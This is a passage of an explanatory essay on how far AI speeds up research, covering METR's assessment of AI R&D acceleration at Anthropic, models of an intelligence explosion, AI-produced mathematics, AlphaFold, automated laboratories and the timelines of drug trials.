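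Noah Smith, who published Naam's review, finds its argument persuasive but isn't sure how much it matters, since individual models are improving steadily anyway. Speed could also increase ability if the agents work on AI itself, because running more experiments at once could produce a cleverer model sooner, even though it wouldn't make the existing agents cleverer. Brown doubts this will make AI research 100 times as fast any time soon, but he doesn't rule out a threefold speedup.

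## AI research as the first measured case

The experiments with teams of agents measured how well they do set tasks, but not what happens to a whole technical field when its researchers suddenly get much more thinking done. AI research is the first field where anyone has been able to observe this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that develop them. In 2026, Anthropic let outsiders examine whether this had sped up its progress.

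### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave them figures on each stage of training and the compute it used, benchmark scores for internal models, and its own forecasts for future models. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

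METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Overall, METR also judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

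The result depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at public models could have argued for a single jump, at the model Mythos, and no other change of pace. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other developers. A company can improve partly by catching up with rivals, so 1.4 may be a better estimate for the whole field.

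Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster at those than at ordinary work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster by comparison. The index has no natural unit, so ten points near the top could represent more or less improvement than ten points lower down.

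METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If 80 percent is right, AI raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). If the same share applies to the estimate that includes other developers, AI raised it to about 1.3 times. Either figure would count against Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. But training compute was still growing, though no faster than before, so these figures measure what extra thinking achieved with increasing amounts of compute.

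Outsiders can't check the 80 percent because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, in which he promises Anthropic will publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks".

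In August, Anthropic published a risk report that put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. It concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

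### Twelve times the output, twice the progress

In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, when using Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research staff was about 4 times, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

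According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the March figure, taken literally, would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all the AI and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. By that standard, we might expect a company whose staff do 12 hours' work in each hour to far more than double its pace.

The employees may be wrong about themselves. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because someone who does their own tasks faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

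People can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but it had increased it by 19 percent, according to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They therefore overrated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce 12 to 8, which is still far more than 2. However, the tools of early 2025 were much weaker, and nobody knows whether people overrate large gains by more than small ones.

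Employees could also report their output accurately but misjudge its value. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who runs twelve analyses where one used to be enough has twelve times the output but may have learned only a little more.

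Another explanation is that the employees are right and something else limits the company. If part of the work used to take about 52 percent of the time, then by Amdahl's law, making that part 12 times as fast makes the whole 1.9 times as fast. The rest of the time might be spent waiting for training runs, for example. If this is the whole explanation, Anthropic already has nearly all the gain it can get from faster thinking, since even instantaneous thinking would raise the figure only to about 2.1.

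The third possibility is that the latest gains have yet to show up in the results. The 1.9 is an average over a year in which the self-reported gain rose from 4 or less to 12. Anthropic finished training its latest internal model in September or October, so its researchers must have done much of the work on it with weaker tools. The pace of research may rise with the square root of what the staff get done, because much of the AI's work is done in parallel and some is duplicated. If so, a fourfold gain would double the pace, which is roughly what METR found, and a 12-fold gain would multiply it by about 3.5 once the results came through.

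Inflated self-reports probably explain part of the difference. One year's average isn't enough to tell whether a bottleneck or a delay explains the rest, but the next year's might be. If a bottleneck is responsible, Anthropic's pace should stay close to where it is even as its models improve, whereas with a delay the pace should rise well above two. METR saw no evidence of a significant obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but said that it isn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

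Forecasters have had trouble predicting even much smaller speedups. Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the slow-corporation thought experiment with Lifland, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### When progress pays for more progress

An intelligence explosion requires more than a doubled pace. Each improvement in AI has to add enough research that the next improvement takes less time than the last. Chan and colleagues examine whether this could happen through better software alone, with no additional chips. The 22 people who wrote the paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

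Suppose AI does all the thinking in AI research. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many equally able researchers, the quantity of thinking doubles. In the idea production function, research effort R is then the number of chips, C, multiplied by the quality of the software, A. Putting this into the formula gives

g = δ × (C × A)^λ ÷ A^β = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

So if λ is larger than β, software improves faster as it gets better. The ratio λ ÷ β is called r, the returns to research effort, and is the number of times software doubles when total research done so far doubles. The table sets λ at 1, so β alone determines r.

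| r | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, with twice the researchers | If the first doubling takes a year, the fourth takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 8 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 1 year |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | About 4 months |

When r is 2, seven doublings take a little over three years, and the eighth takes about a month. When r is below 1, the difficulty of the remaining discoveries grows faster than the number of automated researchers, so progress slows.

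Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would progress ten times as fast as it does today within about a year and a half of full automation. They say the uncertainty in r is substantial and the data are limited.

The estimates also come from research done by people. Copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's work at a different rate than human colleagues do, which would raise or lower λ. Past data can't show how long r would stay above 1, because the easiest improvements in software may come first, as they did in corn and drugs.

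*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a more recent and lower estimate of 1.07 for the returns on efficiency, which is the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of compute. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data fit either progress that fades or progress that takes off. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of about ten.

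### Whether researchers would run out of experiments

AI researchers, human or artificial, test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, a growing population of automated researchers has to share it. Whether that stops an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments, meaning how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out the condition for each outcome in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

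| How easily thinking replaces compute | What an explosion through software alone requires |
|---|---|
| Easily (elasticity above 1) | r above 1 |
| Moderately (elasticity of exactly 1) | r multiplied by thinking's share of research above 1 |
| With difficulty (elasticity below 1) | Discoveries that get easier as software improves |

The middle row already weakens the case for an explosion. If thinking's share is 70 percent, the figure MacAskill and Moorhouse use for research in general, Ho and Whitfill's lower estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.84 and progress fades. Their upper estimate becomes 1.33, which is still high enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think the condition in the last row is fairly implausible. If discoveries got easier in that way, a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

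To find out which row applies, the study looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent their money between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee, while one that needs both in fixed proportions should hardly change the ratio.

The companies bought much more compute per employee, which gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between thinking and compute. By that estimate, each can easily replace the other, so a fixed stock of chips would not stop an intelligence explosion.

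But the largest models also grew enormously, and researchers may need experiments nearly as large to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu's other calculation therefore counts experiments of that size instead of units of compute, and it gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

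The two results come from the same companies and the same spending. Suppose the price of compute halves for a company, but its largest model needs ten times as much compute as before. A full-size experiment then costs five times as much. If the company spends more on compute, we can't tell from its spending record whether it is taking advantage of the lower price or paying more for experiments it can't do without.

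Neither estimate deserves much confidence. They rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had almost no information on how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong.

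Chan and colleagues conclude that limited compute would prevent a software explosion if useful experiments had to grow in step with the largest models, but that nobody yet knows whether they have to. Researchers can sometimes predict how a method will perform in a large model by testing it in very small ones, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

Davidson, who helped write that paper, doubts that compute would stop progress early. More capable researchers could learn more from small experiments, abandon failing ones sooner and choose the most informative ones. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. But Whitfill and Wu point out that it also makes the largest model the company can train more capable, so the company can't run more experiments with models that capable.

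There is also a reason to distrust the formula that produces the cap. In the version with equal weights and ρ at −1, unlimited thinking can at most double the pace of research. Someone with an abacus can do perhaps one operation a second, while a single modern AI chip does about a million billion. If the abacus were the world's only computer, the formula implies that any number of geniuses working for a year would make less progress in algorithms than we make in a millionth of a second. Yet around 1805 Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out by hand a version of the fast Fourier transform, an algorithm that computers still use constantly.

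This shows that the formula can't hold with the same numbers across such an enormous range, but it could still be right about a company that has ten or a hundred times as much thinking and the same chips. Gauss could check his algorithm on paper, whereas a researcher who wants to know whether a training method works in a very large model may have to train one to find out. The abacus example is therefore a good reason to doubt that the cap is exactly two, but it gives little reason to think there is no cap.

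### Tasks that more copies cannot do

Models based on r treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the usual formula, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than he does. Extra compute would not fix this weakness in the models.

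Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks that all have to be done. AI can become more efficient, by doing the tasks it already does with less compute, or more capable, by learning to do more of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how fast research can go. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same compute across more tasks, so each gets less. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

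Tadepalli measures capability using METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes 50 percent of the time. These horizons have doubled every four to seven months, which implies returns of 3.45 for capability, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. The capability interval is also wide, from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, 49 percent of cases led to an explosion. The share was zero when the rate of efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth and 85 percent when it was in the fastest fifth.

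The 49 percent mainly reflects how little anyone knows about these rates. It is probably too high, because the model leaves out compute for training and experiments. In addition, METR measures time horizons on tasks with clear answers, and AI might be improving more slowly at the less well-defined parts of research.

In another model, Cunningham and Shetty compare AI researchers to apple pickers who can reach only to a certain height. A company with more pickers clears the low branches sooner, but it can't get the higher apples until somebody builds a picker with a longer reach. If AI research is like this, automation could cause a burst of easy improvements, followed by progress only as fast as the pickers' reach increases. Tadepalli objects that the model assumes an unlimited supply of pickers, even though compute limits how many a company can run.

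Naam expects conceptual breakthroughs to matter most, because he thinks AI can't keep improving itself without them. Evidence from Anthropic so far gives him some support. Staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions. By McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. METR's index can't show whether Naam is right, because a company can double its benchmark gains by applying known ideas faster, without having more new ones.

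Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They rely partly on earlier work by Davidson and others, who found that automation could cause an explosion even if some tasks are not automated, provided it advances quickly enough in both software and hardware. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has data on which tasks will remain difficult to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

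Training time is another limit, since a large training run can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that a fixed delay of this kind rules out infinite speed, as it did in Yudkowsky's series. This holds even if each generation of AI improves on the last by a larger factor than before. If a new generation arrived every three months, with improvements of 2, 4, 8 and 16 times, the total improvement after a year would still be 1,024-fold. Three months is not a firm minimum, because companies can also improve a model between large training runs.

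### Why other fields may gain less

AI research is about as easy for AI to speed up as any field that needs experiments. Its materials are data and code, so an AI system can change a program, run it and see the result without anyone preparing a sample. Training can use the same quick feedback, because a model can attempt a coding problem many times and learn from the attempts that pass the tests. AI companies also have detailed records of how their own researchers work, and a strong commercial reason to automate that work first. They can use a better model in their own research almost as soon as they have it.

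Chan and colleagues expect biology to depend more on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. They allow that AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technological progress very much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, and companies would have to find suppliers for specialised materials and comply with regulations.

As a rough calculation, suppose the staff at Anthropic are 12 times as fast at the thinking part of their work, and that this explains all of the 1.9-fold acceleration. With the same AI, a biology laboratory where thinking takes a fifth of the time would become only 1.2 times as fast. If better thinking also let the biologists skip half their experiments, the laboratory would become about 2.4 times as fast, which is a larger gain than Anthropic's.

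Some experiments in AI research are slow and expensive. An engineer who designs circuit boards can test a new one cheaply in days, while one large training run may take an AI company months and a great deal of money. So some fields that work with physical things could speed up more than AI research has, if robots or technicians can build the prototypes quickly enough. But few fields have equipment that grows as fast as an AI company's supply of chips. A laboratory with the same AI and the same few microscopes every year would be a harder test, and nobody has run that test yet.

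## How far reasoning can replace experiment in mathematics, biology and medicine

Mathematicians need no microscopes, reagents or patients, so their field shows what extra thinking can achieve with almost no physical limits. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and drug developers also have to wait for people to recover or fall ill.

### A year of AI mathematics

In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only found existing papers that the keeper of the list didn't know about, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose setters had kept their proofs private. OpenAI estimated in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026)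 that at least five of the model's ten proofs were probably right.

By August an early version of GPT-6 Astra had produced new results on ten open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the computing used to find the solutions cost about $2,000 at retail prices. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so the model had more help from people than OpenAI's announcement implied.

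On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by another internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Counting each family as one problem, it made publishable progress on perhaps one in eleven. OpenAI had expanded its tests on such problems because its models had reached the top of its existing mathematics benchmarks.

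The average result took about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. If each family counts as one result, the 372 results together took about as much compute as one copy of ChatGPT Pro running for a month and a half, not counting failed attempts.

### How many of the proofs are right?

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper, and two others depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 are 2.4 percent of the 722 manuscripts, but the error rate could be much higher, because hardly anyone had yet read the rest closely.

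The safest results are those with a formal proof in Lean, because a computer can check every step. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that about a third of the results had one at release. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an OpenAI representative as saying that about half had gone out without full verification. Both figures can be right if OpenAI also counted other kinds of checking. The formal proofs were unevenly spread. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

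Checking proofs has since become much faster. In early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. In November, Anthropic announced that it could do the same in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. Quanta Magazine adds that the start-up Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that fills tens of thousands of pages and that nobody fully understood. Axiom found 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers.

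On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof by its models of the Kakeya conjecture in every number of dimensions. The conjecture concerns the least area in which an infinitely thin needle can turn round. OpenAI also said its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly computers must solve certain problems. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports that both proofs had Lean versions the day after the models produced them.

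The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI's model proved that the theory is mathematically consistent, which is the first half of another Millennium Prize problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI initially kept the 1,147-page proof private. Five outside physicists assessed it during that time and accepted the result on 10 November. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean code stated the right problem, but did not claim to understand the written proof fully, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

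A computer can confirm a theorem well before any person understands why it is true. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes how his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, tried to read the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a result she had worked towards for most of her career. The proof has a Lean certificate, meaning a computer has checked it, but she couldn't read it without AI help and compared it to the work of "someone who’s on psychedelics". People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they can't easily learn new methods from the proof, and those methods are often more valuable than the theorem.

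### What can people make with the new theorems?

The results are strong evidence that a shortage of skilled thinking was holding mathematics back. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, told Mint that the existence proof builds on a programme that one man, Tadeusz Balaban, began in the 1980s. Witten believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. But he expects the proof to change little about how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory.

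Several other results show how far a discovery can be from a technology. Aaronson picks out, among others, a way to multiply very large numbers that beats a barrier from the 1960s. Its running time grows as n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, where n is the number of digits, instead of n × log n. Even for numbers with a trillion digits, this saves less than a trillionth of the time. Another proof shows that a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could consult the right reference table, but gives no efficient way to construct the table.

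A new method that multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) faster in theory may not speed up AI systems in practice, even though they spend most of their time on this task. The previous theoretical record-holders all have such large overheads that nobody uses them, and the new method may have the same problem. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also doesn't automatically provide a faster program for any practical task, as Dir.bg points out.

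Some of these theorems may matter a great deal for technology, but a few weeks is far too short to judge.

### Which experiments did AlphaFold replace?

The best example of reasoning replacing experiment in biology is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. To find the shape by X-ray crystallography, biologists have to make the protein, purify it, crystallize it and record how the crystals scatter X-rays. This can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable crystals.

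AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. It uses two kinds of data:

- About 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, where biologists have deposited their measurements since 1971. AlphaFold learned from these how sequences and shapes correspond.
- Sequences of related proteins from many species. If two amino acids far apart on the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.

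In a blind test in 2020, teams predicted protein structures that experimenters had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error along the protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, and the next best system's was nearly three times as large. DeepMind has since released AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins. If a biologist needs only the approximate shape of one of them, looking it up can replace the experiment.

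Other experiments remain necessary. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared AlphaFold's predictions with crystallographers' data and found that even confident predictions were sometimes wrong in important details. They concluded that the predictions are useful hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. For example, a drug designer may need to know how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it, which a single predicted shape doesn't show.

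AlphaFold was also trained on unusually good data, because thousands of laboratories had measured protein structures and stored the results in a common format. Nobody has comparable data on what each possible drug does to the human body.

### New findings in old data

AI systems can also find things in data that biologists have collected but not fully analysed. In OpenAI's project on disrupted genes in the mouse brain, the analysis took 32 minutes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. PerturbAI, the biotechnology company that worked with OpenAI, estimated that people would have needed months to a year, but nobody ran a human team alongside to test this, as IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* notes. The estimate also assumes that people would have worked through the disruptions one at a time, while a larger team could have divided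 them up.

One lead concerns DCTN1, a gene associated with a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's. Disrupting DCTN1 made the genes that produce cholesterol more active. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells that transported cholesterol badly made more of it. The connection suggests how a faulty DCTN1 gene might damage neurons, but biologists have to test this explanation in living cells.

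Experts compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one report from many AI agents and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They preferred the many agents' report in 75 percent of their reviews and the single agent's in 16.7 percent, with ties in the rest, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). These reviews measure how convincing the experts found the explanations, which may be very different from how many are true.

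PerturbAI had spent months producing the data from about eight million cells. Suppose that producing the data takes four months, human analysis takes eight, and testing the best leads takes another twelve. Cutting the analysis to half an hour would shorten the project from 24 months to about 16, making it 1.5 times as fast. Applying the same analysis to thousands of older datasets may bring a larger benefit, because the experimental work for those is already finished.

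Anthropic's disputed enzyme discovery also came from existing data. The company gave 950 agents a database of DNA sequences and asked them to look for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours they picked 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, a job that Anthropic says can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. An agent noticed that the DNA next to the gene for one unusual enzyme had a repeating pattern somewhat like CRISPR's, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

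Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group had not published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier published work on the system, as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports.

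If Mestre's suspicion is right, the 21-hour result overstates what the agents can do without a head start. If Anthropic is right, the agents independently found in less than a day something a human group had worked on for years, although Mestre's group presumably did much more than find the pattern. Either way, nobody yet knows what the system does, and finding out will take experiments, as it did with CRISPR.

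### Can a chatbot replace laboratory skill?

An AI that directs experiments through human assistants depends on their manual skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted a series of tasks that together model a virology procedure. All could use the internet, but only half could also use AI chatbots.

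In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6, so the data are also consistent with no benefit.

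The trial tested whether mid-2025 chatbots could make up for a beginner's lack of practice, and suggests that they helped a little at most. But so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. It didn't test today's models, which are far more capable, or what AI adds for trained biologists, who already know how to keep cells alive. It also didn't test whether AI can choose better experiments, which is the main way Yudkowsky and others expect AI to speed up science.

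The result supports part of Benjamin Jones's argument that physical tasks limit the speedup from AI. A written protocol may leave out how hard to shake a flask or what healthy cells look like, so someone following it can make mistakes. An AI watching through a camera might correct some of these mistakes as they happen, and robots could avoid others.

### What have automated laboratories gained?

Robots can carry out laboratory experiments, and software can choose the next ones. At the University of Liverpool, Burger and colleagues (2020) used a mobile robot to search for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water when light shines on them. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. People would have needed months to do the same experiments.

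Some of that gain came from choosing experiments well. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) collected results from many automated laboratories and compared their software with simpler methods, such as picking experiments at random. At the median, the simpler method would have needed six times as many experiments to do as well. The software's advantage tended to be larger when there were more ingredients or settings to adjust, because random choices then waste more effort.

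This is one of the few direct measurements of how far reasoning can replace experiments. It probably overstates the gain over current practice, because it compares the software with chance, and experts would do better than chance. But the software used mostly simple statistics and no knowledge of chemistry, so a capable AI might do much better.

In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had a language model, GPT-5, design experiments on making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over several rounds, and the best one cost 40 percent less per gram of protein than the previous record. That is a real gain in production, but they achieved it for a single protein and used a very large number of experiments.

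The software in automated laboratories can also misinterpret results. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because the software had misidentified known ones. Faster experiments are much less useful if the interpretation is unreliable, but interpretation is cognitive work, so better AI should improve it.

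### Why does a drug take so long?

Developing a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years, as *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) notes. Most of that time goes to testing the drug in people. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, calculated each stage's average length and success rate for 2011 to 2020.

| Stage | Main purpose | Average length | Share that move on |
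|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Check safety and dose in a few people | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | Look for signs that the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirm the benefit in a large group | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Decide whether to approve it | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All stages | | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

The easiest work to automate is often a small part of the whole. Anthropic says the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time for writing clinical study documents from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Even if this is accurate, ten weeks is less than 2 percent of a ten-year programme.

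Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four before clinical trials and six in them. If AI makes the work before trials ten times as fast, that work takes 0.4 years and the drug arrives after 6.4 years, a speedup of about 1.6 times. Reducing the work before trials to no time at all would save only about another five months. If the period from the first trial to approval instead takes 10.5 years, the industry average, the same tenfold improvement shortens development from 14.5 years to 10.9, a speedup of only 1.3 times.

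Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung disease. AI helped both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and getting from the choice of protein to a candidate drug took about 18 months. The company announced the candidate in February 2021 and published the results of a 12-week Phase II trial with 71 patients in June 2025. Patients on the highest dose could on average breathe out 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but the trial was short and had fewer than 20 people in each group, and the drug still needed much larger trials.

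Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has got further in clinical trials. Its designers relied mainly on physics-based computer simulations of how molecules bind to the target protein, with some machine learning. In December 2025 its owner, Takeda, reported that the drug had cleared patients' skin better than a placebo in two Phase III trials. Other programmes have failed. In 2025 the company Recursion dropped a drug identified using AI as a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, because early signs of benefit did not last.

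Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted how many molecules discovered by AI-focused biotechnology companies succeeded in clinical trials. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, but the sample is too small to distinguish this from the usual 29 percent. AI may already be good at designing molecules that are safe and behave well in the body. Phase II mostly tests whether biologists were right about the cause of the disease, and that is harder to learn from a computer.

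### How the COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

Trials can take much less than six years. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went from a published genome to emergency use in the United States in just over 11 months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists in China publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Moderna and American government scientists settle the vaccine's design |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose |
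| 27 July | Phase III begins |
| 18 December | The American regulator authorises emergency use |

The design took two of the 342 days, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 percent of the time. Even the two-day design depended on years of earlier experiments on related viruses, in which researchers had found how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. A better mind might have found this sooner, but that would have helped more before the pandemic than during it.

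The Covid-19 vaccine trials were fast because governments paid for large studies at once, companies overlapped stages that they usually run in sequence, and infection was common. Moderna's Phase III trial had about 30,000 volunteers. In the main analysis, 185 people who received the placebo fell ill, compared with 11 who received the vaccine. If infections had been a tenth as common, the company would have needed about ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long to see as many cases.

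The vaccines therefore show that money and urgency can remove much of the usual delay without greater intelligence, but they don't show that every trial can be as short.

### More drugs at the same speed

Even if each drug took nearly as long as before, AI could still produce far more drugs per year, for example by testing several at once. If each drug that enters trials has a 7.9 percent chance of approval, and the chances are independent, ten drugs for the same disease have a 56 percent chance of producing at least one success. Testing them one after another could take a century, while testing them together takes no longer than testing one. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of the disease, they will all fail.

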